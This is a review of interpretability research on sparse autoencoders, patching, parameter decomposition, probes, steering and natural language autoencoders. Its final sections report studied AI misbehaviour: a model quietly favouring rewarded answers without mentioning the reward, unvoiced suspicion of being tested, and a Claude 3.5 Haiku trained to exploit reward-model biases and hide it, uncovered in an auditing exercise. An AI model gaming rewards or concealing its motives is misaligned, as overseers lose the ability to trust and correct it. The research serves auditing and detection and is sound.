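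Comparing runs with different seeds should make soft-frozen directions easier to detect. Suppose a latent starts at perpendicular random directions in two runs, and in both it moves as far towards the same feature as the soft-frozen rule allows. If the feature is perpendicular to both starts, the similarity between the two latents is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, far below the usual threshold of 0.7. Ordinary SAEs often pass that threshold, so many of their directions must move further from their starts than the rule allows. But after 5% of training, most of the directions in one SAE studied by Korznikov and colleagues were still close to their random starts, even though the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

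### What a null test establishes

If a randomised version scores as well as the original, the score is not evidence of what the randomisation removed. Heap and colleagues removed everything the network had learned, so a similar explanation score cannot show that a latent reflects learning. Korznikov and colleagues removed most of what the decoder had learned, so a similar score cannot show that the decoder's directions are right. Neither result shows that the original SAE's latents are wrong. A latent for "papers" in a trained model may be part of a computation, even though a random model also has a latent for it.

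If the randomised version scores much worse, the measure at least responds to something that the randomisation removed. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared measures for image SAEs on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. Only the measures that used human annotations of the images clearly separated the trained SAEs from the other two, and one of these measures dropped almost to zero for both. That measure is therefore a better test of whether an SAE has learned human concepts, but the network might still not use those concepts.

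*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how large that remaining gap can be. It used TopK SAEs on two small Pythia models and linked each latent to the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active. A latent passed if that token was more than four times as common as usual. The test rejected all 16 artificial latents, which included random directions, scrambled latents and noisy copies of real ones.

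The second test was whether removing each passing latent's contribution from the activation made the model worse at predicting the linked token in particular. It did for 45% of the 405 latents that could be tested, compared with 0.5% of control latents that were similarly active but linked to other tokens. Passing the first test was therefore informative about a latent's effects, but more than half of the tested latents failed the second.

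The second test may have caused some of those failures. On the smaller model, it detected 90% of directions that the researchers had constructed to affect a chosen token, and it supported 40% of the real latents. On the larger model, removing such directions often had the wrong effect, so a failure there is hard to interpret. Activating latents where they were normally silent gave a more favourable result, with 65% having the predicted effect.

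## Intervention experiments

Researchers have to change a latent as well as observe it to find out whether a network uses the latent's direction. In the imagined fish classifier, the finger and fish units were active together on most training photographs, but removing each in turn would show that only the finger unit affects the answers.

Researchers can set a latent to zero (ablation), raise it above its usual value (steering) or give it the value it has on another input (patching). If the output changes, the edit caused the change. An unchanged output is weaker evidence, because another part of the network may take over, as one half of the mouse brain did in the experiment described earlier. A changed output can also mislead if the edit works through a route the network doesn't normally use.

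### Keeping the reconstruction error

Anyone who edits an SAE's latents has to decide what to do with the part of the activation that the SAE misses. Call the activation h, and let the columns of a matrix D be the decoder directions. Then

h = b + Dz + e

where e is the reconstruction error. To change the latents from z to z′, one could replace h with b + Dz′. But this also deletes e, so the output may change because of the edit or because of the missing error. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps the error:

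h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

In the worked SAE example, the activation was (3.2, 1.6, 0.1) and the reconstruction was (3.2, 1.6, 0), so the error was (0, 0, 0.1). Removing latent 3, which had the value 2 and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), gives (2, 0, 0.1) if we keep the error and (2, 0, 0) if we drop it. Suppose a later layer computes the first number plus 20 times the third. Its original result is 5.2. Removing the latent while keeping the error lowers the result to 4, so latent 3 contributed 1.2. Dropping the error as well lowers it to 2, and 2 of that 3.2 drop comes from the missing error.

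Reconstruction error has a large effect in real models. GPT-4's predictions became much worse when Gao and colleagues replaced its activations with reconstructions, without editing any latents.

An intervention can produce an unrealistic activation even when it keeps the reconstruction error. Setting a latent to ten times its usual value, or activating two latents that never occur together, can put the network in a state that no text would produce. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore suggest controls such as random edits of the same size and replacement values taken from real inputs.

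### The subspace illusion

Even a small, well-controlled edit can give the wrong idea of how a network works. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (a, b), and the output equals b. The first number is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The second is always 0, so the output is always 0 and the network doesn't use the concept.

To patch along a direction v of length 1, we change the activation's reading along v to the reading from another input and leave everything perpendicular to v alone:

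h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h)v

With v = (1, 1)/√2, we can patch from (1, 0), where the concept is present, into (−1, 0), where it is absent. The readings along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds √2v = (1, 1). The result is (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1. No ordinary input affects the output through this route, so the patch gives the false impression that v carries the concept to the output.

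The direction v is the sum of two directions. The activation's component along the first varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output. Its component along the second can change the output but is dormant, meaning it never varies. Patching along either direction alone therefore does nothing. Patching along v can change the output because the difference in the first component also shifts the second.

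In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) named this the interpretability illusion for subspace patching and looked for it in GPT-2 Small. The model's task, which they used again in their later work on supervised dictionaries, was to name the person who receives something. To do this, the model needs to know which of the two names in the sentence comes first. A method called distributed alignment search found directions that changed this information when patched.

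They ran the search in a feed-forward layer that contributes very little, according to the earlier analysis of this task, and in the residual stream just after that layer. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output, so all information at that token has to pass through it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 0% the preference is unchanged, and above 100% the model prefers the wrong name on average.

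| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, and replacing the whole activation did not reproduce the effect. The output weights map the layer's 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later computation. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random matrices, they still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one.

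They found the same pattern when they made a larger model, GPT-2 XL, output "Rome" as the Eiffel Tower's location. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing the weights of a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

Makelov and colleagues conclude that an intervention can change a model's behaviour without locating the feature behind it. They don't reject patching, since the residual-stream direction passed their tests. That direction also had a similarity of 0.78 to the one that most strongly shifts the attention of the heads that copy the name. They recommend gathering such additional evidence before treating a direction as one the network uses.

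### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think such directions reflect how a network distributes information, and that a good method should find them. A network's activations naturally vary along dimensions that later layers ignore, so the researchers see no reason to reject a direction because part of it is disconnected.

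Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects good directions. They use a small network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third number carries the signal, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass. Patching along it from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues then removed the disconnected part of the direction, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that raised the output to only 1.8.

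That result depends on scaling. The leftover direction has a length of about 0.45, and a patch requires a length of 1. After rescaling, the output is 5 and the good direction passes. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because its leftover part points the same way. The network has only one output, so every direction has the same connected part, and this example can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues had called the labels in this network artificial, because rotating the three numbers can swap the roles of the good and misleading directions.

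Wu and colleagues object more strongly to the experiments. The patch in the feed-forward layer made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, so they think it failed to find anything. A large percentage fall in preference can also be trivial. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for it halves, but its answer stays the same. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the search learned a separate direction for each pair of facts, so it may have found only a way to produce one answer.

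Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the first objection, noting that several components usually contribute to the answer in this task and that three with an effect of this size would be enough to change it. This is reasonable because the average preference for the correct name is large to begin with, at odds of about 33 to 1. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they also found the name order in the residual stream after the same layer (70% of answers changed) and hardly at all in the feed-forward layer (4%), so the two groups agree on where the information is. The two-number example is still enough to show that a successful patch doesn't identify a variable the network uses, whatever the phenomenon is called and however often it occurs.

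An SAE is less exposed to this problem than a search for effective directions. In the two-number example, b never varies, so a latent that wrote to b would only increase the reconstruction error. The SAE would instead learn directions along a, and editing them would correctly have no effect. But the directions an SAE learns in practice are approximate, and a large edit along a slightly wrong one could still activate a dormant pathway.

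### Input features and output features

A latent can be a good detector and still be useless for changing the behaviour that its label suggests. Imagine a latent that is active on the words "cup of" and makes the model more likely to continue with "tea" or "coffee". Someone reading the texts that activate it would call it a "cup of" latent, but raising its value would make the model start to mention drinks. The label is accurate, but it describes what activates the latent rather than the latent's effect on the output.

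Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish input-oriented from output-oriented descriptions of a latent, following Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues. In 2025 that group found that input-oriented descriptions, which are written from the texts that activate a latent, often failed to predict its effect on the output. They proposed output-oriented descriptions, based on the tokens a latent makes more likely, and found that combining both kinds worked best.

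Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, also in 2025, gave each latent one score for how well it captures a pattern in the input and another for its effect on the output. Few latents scored highly on both. If steering with a latent fails, that is therefore weak evidence that the latent doesn't detect its input pattern. Choosing latents by the texts that activate them is also a poor way to find ones that change the output. These results fit the null-control study described earlier, in which removing a latent specifically harmed prediction of its associated token in fewer than half of cases.

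### Sparse feature circuits

Most computations involve many latents across several layers. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks and colleagues, represents such a computation as a graph in which the nodes are latents and an edge means that one latent affects another. For example, a graph explaining why a model writes "the keys are" instead of "the keys is" might connect a latent for plural nouns to a later one that promotes plural verbs.

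The graph also includes reconstruction errors as nodes. Suppose two latents contribute 1.5 and 1 to the model's preference for "are", and an error contributes another 1.5. A graph of latents alone would leave out more than a third of the effect. Including the error node shows how much of the computation the dictionary misses, but not what that part does. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept the grammar circuits as evidence that the latents have a role in the computation, at least on the sentences tested.

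Testing every node separately would take too long, so researchers often estimate effects from gradients, multiplying the change in a latent by how sensitive the output is to it. This estimate can be badly wrong when the output is saturated. Suppose the output equals a latent's value z up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger values. At z = 3, the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero, but removing the latent by setting z to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Gradients are useful for choosing candidates, but researchers still have to remove the chosen nodes to check their effects.

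### Decomposing the weights instead

All these methods first find units in the activations and then test whether the network uses them. Parameter decomposition includes the test in the definition of a unit. It splits the network's weights into components and tests which ones can be removed on a given input without changing the output.

Each weight matrix W becomes a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

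Each term, called a subcomponent, measures the activation along its direction v and writes the result along its direction u. Subcomponents that work together can form a larger component. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, list four properties that the parts should have:

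- **Faithful to the parameters:** the parts add up to the network's original weights.
- **Minimal:** as few parts as possible are important on any one input.
- **Mechanistically faithful:** the important parts produce the same output with any combination of the other parts left in or taken out.
- **Simple:** each part contains as little machinery as possible.

The third test is much stricter than checking whether the important parts are sufficient on their own. Suppose one part adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant under the weaker test. Both count as important under the stricter test because removing only one changes the output by 3.

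The strict test also rules out a lookup table, in which each training text has its own part that produces exactly the right output for that text, and all the other parts are declared unimportant. Each part would pass when used alone, but the strict test also leaves in some of the other parts, which would ruin the output. The test should prevent feature splitting for the same reason, since many narrow parts that do the same job would have far too large a combined effect whenever several were left in.

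### Tests on networks with known mechanisms

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) turned this definition into a practical training method. A small auxiliary network predicts a causal importance g for each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (freely removable) to 1 (indispensable). During training, the method multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. If g is 0.3, for example, any factor from 0.3 to 1 should leave the output unchanged. A penalty keeps the importances low, so a subcomponent should get a high value only if shrinking it would change the output.

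They tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. One was the superposition network described at the start, in which the mechanism for each feature is the part of the weights that reads that feature and writes its direction. Others spread a computation over several layers. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all of them, including two harder networks on which the earlier method had failed. That method also required researchers to choose in advance how many parts would be active, which nobody knows for a real network.

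These results are better evidence about a network's own computation than tests on artificial activations, because the toy networks compute something. But Bushnaq and colleagues also used their knowledge of the answer to decide which subcomponents belonged together, which nobody can do for a language model.

### A 67-million-parameter language model

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere applied a new version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed 24 weight matrices and used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were important at each token. Because random removals rarely find the most damaging combination, the new version also searches for it directly.

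The decomposition reproduces the model fairly well under mild tests. The original model's prediction loss was 2.71, compared with 2.72 with every subcomponent present, 2.84 with random removals, and 2.94 to 3.02 with only the important subcomponents. The original model's loss was in that last range after roughly a tenth of its training.

It does much worse under the test that defines it. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the predictions had diverged from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure (KL divergence). The divergence reached 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, when the output no longer resembled the original. So the model needs some sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness but don't know how much is enough. They don't think it should be complete, because a determined search can exploit random interference between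 parts that the network doesn't use.

They compared the method with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding the same activation:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| How well do a few active units reproduce the model? | Better than transcoders under each method's usual training; no consistent advantage when the training objectives matched |
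| Are the units easy to interpret? | About as easy as ordinary transcoders in intruder tests, after the researchers ignored importances under 0.1 |
| Do more available units lead to splitting? | The number in use stayed nearly constant across an eightfold range, while transcoders used more |

The result on splitting is the clearest advantage, and the strict removal test gives a good reason to expect it. But a stable number of units doesn't show that separate runs find the same ones. Interpretability was mixed in individual cases. For example, one subcomponent that helps the model write "her" after "princess" is important on female names but also in scientific text.

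The decomposition also distinguishes when a subcomponent is active from when it is important. One subcomponent responds strongly to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only when they follow words like "it" or "there", as in "there is" but not "she is". A researcher who recorded only its activity would have described it too broadly.

### How small a circuit can look

The same study gives reason to doubt circuits found with weaker tests. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could produce this prediction with all the others removed, and found six. These suggest a simple explanation in which one path carries the information that a princess is female and another uses the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. But on their own, the six give "her" a probability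 of 0.895, higher than in the full model.

But when the researchers put back the most harmful combination of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that took such combinations into account kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under the same test was 0.443. The six subcomponents are enough to produce the word, but they don't suppress competing predictions from the rest of the network.

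Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many published circuits have this problem, because most methods for finding them don't look for harmful combinations. The small circuit is still useful, but its six subcomponents aren't the whole computation. Its two paths were also the strongest in the larger graph, and removing one subcomponent from the full model changed the model's top prediction to "his".

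Bushnaq and colleagues also tried to change the model by hand. They chose a subcomponent that is important on the first character of an emoticon and made it write the direction for the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. This worked, with some side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects, while fine-tuning on only ten did more damage to unrelated text. They describe the example as cherry-picked.

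### Do such mechanisms exist?

Parameter decomposition comes closer than SAEs to defining the variables and operations a network uses, because its units are pieces of the network's own weights. It still assumes that the network consists of separable parts and that only a few matter at a time. This assumption may suit a rule for closing brackets better than a process that steers a whole story towards a happy ending and affects most of its words. The method can find parts that matter on most tokens, since two of the subcomponents it found are important on at least 96% of them. But it penalises such parts, and a 67-million-parameter model may not contain the long-range behaviour needed to test the assumption properly.

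*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says that parts with all four properties would be strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but adds in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. If they don't, training will still produce a list of subcomponents, and the warning sign would be that no short list survives the harmful removals. The collapse after 160 steps could be that sign, but a better search during training might prevent it.

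## Evidence from practical use

Researchers can check whether the features a method finds are useful, even if nobody can say which features are the true ones. On a pragmatic view, a decomposition is good enough if researchers can use it to detect a concept, control a model or find a hidden fault better than they could with other methods. Testing this requires a task and a strong competing method, but no reference features.

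Success at a task isn't always evidence about the network. Suppose a latent for question marks helps someone sort prompts. The prompts contain question marks whatever the network does with them, and even a random network preserves much of its input, so the success shows only that the latent is a useful tool. It would be better evidence if the latent also predicted which prompts the model will refuse, because refusals depend on the model's own computation. The best evidence comes from using the latent to make a claim about the model and then confirming that claim by another method, such as editing activations or finding the responsible training data.

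### Detecting known concepts

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The ordinary methods, which included logistic regression and a small neural network, used Gemma-2-9B's whole activation at the last token of each text. The SAE probes used only 16 or 128 of the latents computed from that activation, chosen because their average values differed most between the two classes.

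Anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will overstate their value. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data and uses only that one on the test data. They compared the practitioner's test scores with and without SAE probes among the available methods. When data was plentiful and balanced, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. SAE probes also brought no meaningful gain when training examples were few or one class was rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did no better when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

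One latent shows how this last failure can happen. It detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations its AUC was 0.64, because it was not active on the French phrase.

An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the competing methods still used only the last token. When those methods could also combine information from several tokens, the win rate fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they looked for a stronger competing method.

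Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test in 2025 on the practically important task of detecting users who want help with something harmful. They trained on some jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) and tested on others. They also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. A linear probe on the activations reached an AUC of 0.999 on the new kinds of prompts. Single SAE latents did worse, and small groups of latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but less accurate on new ones, where the team had expected SAEs to have an advantage.

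Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. The SAEs were also losing relevant information, since a linear probe on their reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than a probe on the original activations. Because of these results and similar failures elsewhere, the team made SAE research a lower priority.

### Why a probe can win

Labels give the probe a large advantage because they specify the distinction that matters, and training can use any direction in the activation to draw it. An SAE's directions are fixed before anyone chooses a question, and the best direction for "harmful intent" may be a mixture of many latents. So it is unsurprising that probes win on examples like their training data. Their success on new kinds of examples is stronger evidence against SAEs.

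Marks, who co-wrote the work on sparse feature circuits, replied to the DeepMind team that even a perfect SAE might do worse in such a comparison. On this view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that hypothesis can be false even if every latent is right.

Another commenter imagined that the model represents "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it. An SAE that found the model's own concept exactly would then score worse than a probe fitted to the benchmark's concept. This could have happened in the DeepMind test, which counted a prompt as harmful even if the jailbreak worked and the model no longer refused. The commenter suggested predicting the model's refusals instead, which would be a fairer test of whether latents match the network's variables. But SAEs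 are trained to preserve the activation, so the information missing from their reconstructions is still a failure even if the concepts differ.

### Steering towards known concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for both detection and steering on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of SAE latents, so in principle the SAEs had a latent for each one. The labelled methods learned each concept from 144 examples, half of which contained it. One of the simplest, difference in means, uses the direction

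w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

The dot product of an activation with w serves to detect the concept, and adding a multiple of w steers the model towards it.

A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, as for an answer that ignores the question and only talks about the Golden Gate Bridge.

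Prompting was the best method for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Methods such as difference in means were best at detection. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were not competitive at either task. Prompting's success is weak evidence about features, because developers train these models to follow instructions. The comparison with difference in means is more informative, because that method, like SAE steering, adds a single direction.

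Later work has narrowed the gap in steering. AxBench relied on descriptions of the inputs that activate a latent, which are a poor guide to its effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found that choosing latents by their effect on the output closes most of the gap. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) adds that the latents with the highest statistical scores are not the best set for steering. Other latents whose directions resemble a probe's can work about as well, which would be expected if the SAE had split the concept across several latents.

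Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found latents by matching them to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts instead of relying on automatic descriptions. They removed latents with little effect on the output and kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the strength of the edit for each latent separately, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one setting for all. The latents then steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, though still not as well as prompting. This shows that some latents are good for steering, but not that an SAE will have a good latent for a concept someone chooses in advance, because the method kept only the concepts that matched well.

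Labels can't explain every case in which features from unsupervised decomposition do worse than other methods. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tested whether steering could make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, using 70 questions in 32 languages. The score combines how often the answers are in the right language with how relevant they are.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 84.5 |
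| Neurons specific to a language | 80.1 |
| Instruction in the prompt, in English | 67.7 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference between average SAE latent values | 42.3 |
| Principal components | 15.1 |

Both difference methods used the same kind of labels, yet the SAE version scored half as much. Since an activation is the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, we can write

difference in activations = decoded difference in latents + difference in errors

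The SAE version leaves out the second term. If the error differs systematically between languages, the SAE misses some of the information about language. The two methods also scaled their edits differently and, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, used different layers (20 for activations and 25 for latents), so we can't attribute the gap to the SAE's directions alone. The probe's low score also shows that a labelled direction can be good for detection but poor for steering.

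### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), three of whom also developed the atomic theory, argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that these contests test SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In detection and steering, a person supplies the concept and the method acts on it, whereas in discovery the person is trying to find the concept. For example, someone who wants to know which properties of a headline attract clicks can't train a probe without already having a candidate property. An SAE supplies thousands of candidates. The answer may be a familiar concept, such as surprise, as long as nobody knew beforehand that it was relevant.

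Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses that Movva, Peng and colleagues published in 2025. Researchers first train an SAE on embeddings of texts, then select the latents that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and have a language model describe each one. Each description is a hypothesis to test on other texts. On real datasets, including headlines and US congressional speeches, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as competing methods.

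This is good evidence that SAEs are useful for discovery, but it reveals little about the embedding model. If headlines that express surprise get more clicks, that is a fact about headlines and readers. The model only has to preserve enough information for the SAE to detect the surprise.

The same is true when researchers use latents to find faults in a dataset. The DeepMind team noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. All the harmful prompts were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions. The team corrected this before running the main comparison, so the SAE also helped improve the test of the linear probe it was being compared with. They point out that an SAE for a different model could have revealed the same fault.

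Simpler methods can sometimes lead to the same discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that seemed to conflict with some labels in a well-known grammar dataset. The majority vote of three language models then differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. Logistic regression also flagged mislabelled sentences. But on the sentences where the vote differed from the label, the single latent was much more accurate than logistic regression, which had been trained on the faulty labels. So an unsupervised direction can have an advantage when the labels are wrong.

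Features found in protein models can be checked against biological knowledge that the models were not given as labels. In 2025 Simon and Zou trained SAEs on ESM-2, which learns from protein sequences alone, and compared the latents with expert-curated annotations in the Swiss-Prot database. Up to 2,548 latents per layer matched annotations such as binding sites, covering up to 143 biological concepts, compared with at most 46 neurons per layer, covering 15 concepts. Some latents matched no known annotation, and others pointed to annotations that seemed to be missing from the database.

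The annotations are independent of the SAE, so the matches are strong evidence that the latents track real properties of proteins. The matches don't show that ESM-2 uses those properties when it predicts a sequence. A latent that matches no annotation could be a discovery or an artefact of the SAE, and finding out which requires further biological work.

Discovery provides evidence about the network when the question is about the network and someone tests the answer. Peng, Movva and colleagues also discuss work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who used relatives of SAEs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. At the end of a first line that closed with "grab it", they found a latent for "rabbit", a possible ending for the second line, which suggested that the model plans its rhymes. They tested this by suppressing the latent, and the model ended the second line with a different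 word.

### Concepts with no human word

All these discoveries were concepts that people could describe once they saw them. A network may also have concepts that people have no word for. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should invent new words for such concepts, and for human concepts that they want to teach to models. To demonstrate this, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors that represent them. One word controls the length of answers, and another makes answers more varied.

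Training a model on a new word lets people use a concept before anyone can define it. They can put the word in a prompt to ask for an answer with the new property, just as they would ask for a polite one. But the researchers chose the properties themselves, length and variety, and trained the words on examples. The demonstration therefore shows that people can teach a model a new word, but not that they can find a concept only the model has. A trained word could also produce the right behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

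Chess provides a better test of whether people can learn a machine's concept. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero by computing directions that separated its activations for lines of play its search preferred from those for inferior lines. AlphaZero's choices therefore replaced human labels. The researchers kept a direction only if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games, and if training another network on positions that illustrated it made that network better at choosing AlphaZero's moves.

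Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. They received no verbal definitions of the concepts, so a low explanation score would not have ruled these concepts out. But with only four players, general practice with such positions could explain some of the improvement. The result also shows only that the positions teach something about good play, not that AlphaZero chooses its moves by computing these particular directions.

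### Turning activations into text

Auditors who examine a model before its release often don't know what they are looking for, so they need to discover unexpected behavior more than detect known behavior. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic has used for this purpose. The tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), replaces the SAE's list of latent values with a few short paragraphs of text.

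It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation and writes an explanation. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V(h) the verbaliser's text and R the reconstructor. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from its errors in the ordinary way.

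Without initial training, the verbaliser produced nonsense. The researchers first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in the text. This gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty to keep the text readable, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The explanations also became better at revealing known facts, such as a user's occupation, though some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

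The clearest success came from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case where it replied in Russian, the explanations referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. This suggested that the model had learned from faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. The researchers later found such examples in the training data. The explanations were therefore evidence about the network as well as useful, because they led to a specific prediction that turned out to be true.

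The researchers also tested explanations by editing them. They prompted Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation, converted both versions into activations and added the difference at a single token. The model then chose odd numbers more often than after a random edit. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it seems to have changed something the model represented about the reward. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur in the public version of the model.

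### Checking explanations for invention

The explanations often contain false statements. For a text on Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract the claims it could check against the input. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

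The explanations were also tested for a hidden code between the two copies. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly, so the reconstructor relies mainly on the meaning of the text, not its exact wording.

Good reconstruction doesn't prove that an explanation is true. If the verbaliser always wrote "mouse" for "rabbit" and the reconstructor learned to read "mouse" as "rabbit", reconstruction would be perfect, and translating the explanation into French would preserve the mistake. Such a complete swap is unlikely, since the verbaliser and reconstructor both learn the ordinary meanings of words from the initial summaries. SAEs have a similar problem, because a change to the dictionary can cancel out a change to the latent values, leaving the reconstruction unchanged.

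A false detail can also help the reconstructor. The name of the wrong Korean chronicle still identifies the period and type of text, so it may bring the reconstruction closer to the original activation. This fits the finding that deleting false claims related to the text worsened reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training while explained variance rose. We would expect that rate to fall if reconstruction quality measured truth.

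These checks cover only claims about the input. Nobody can look up whether a model suspects that it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the explanations mentioned testing more or less often when they should. They examined the explanations for 50 random tokens in each conversation and counted the conversation if any of them mentioned a test. The share of conversations counted was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions it was 4%. The share rose when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. This supports using the explanations to compare conditions, but the percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

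### An audit with a known answer

To test the tool on a complete audit, the researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had given a hidden motive. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study, which taught it that reward models (the models that score a language model's answers during training) have 52 biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Anthropic then trained it to exploit many of these biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents investigated the resulting model with different sets of tools.

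Agents with an NLA could identify the motive without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any setting. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. The NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the habits, but it helped them explain the ones they found.

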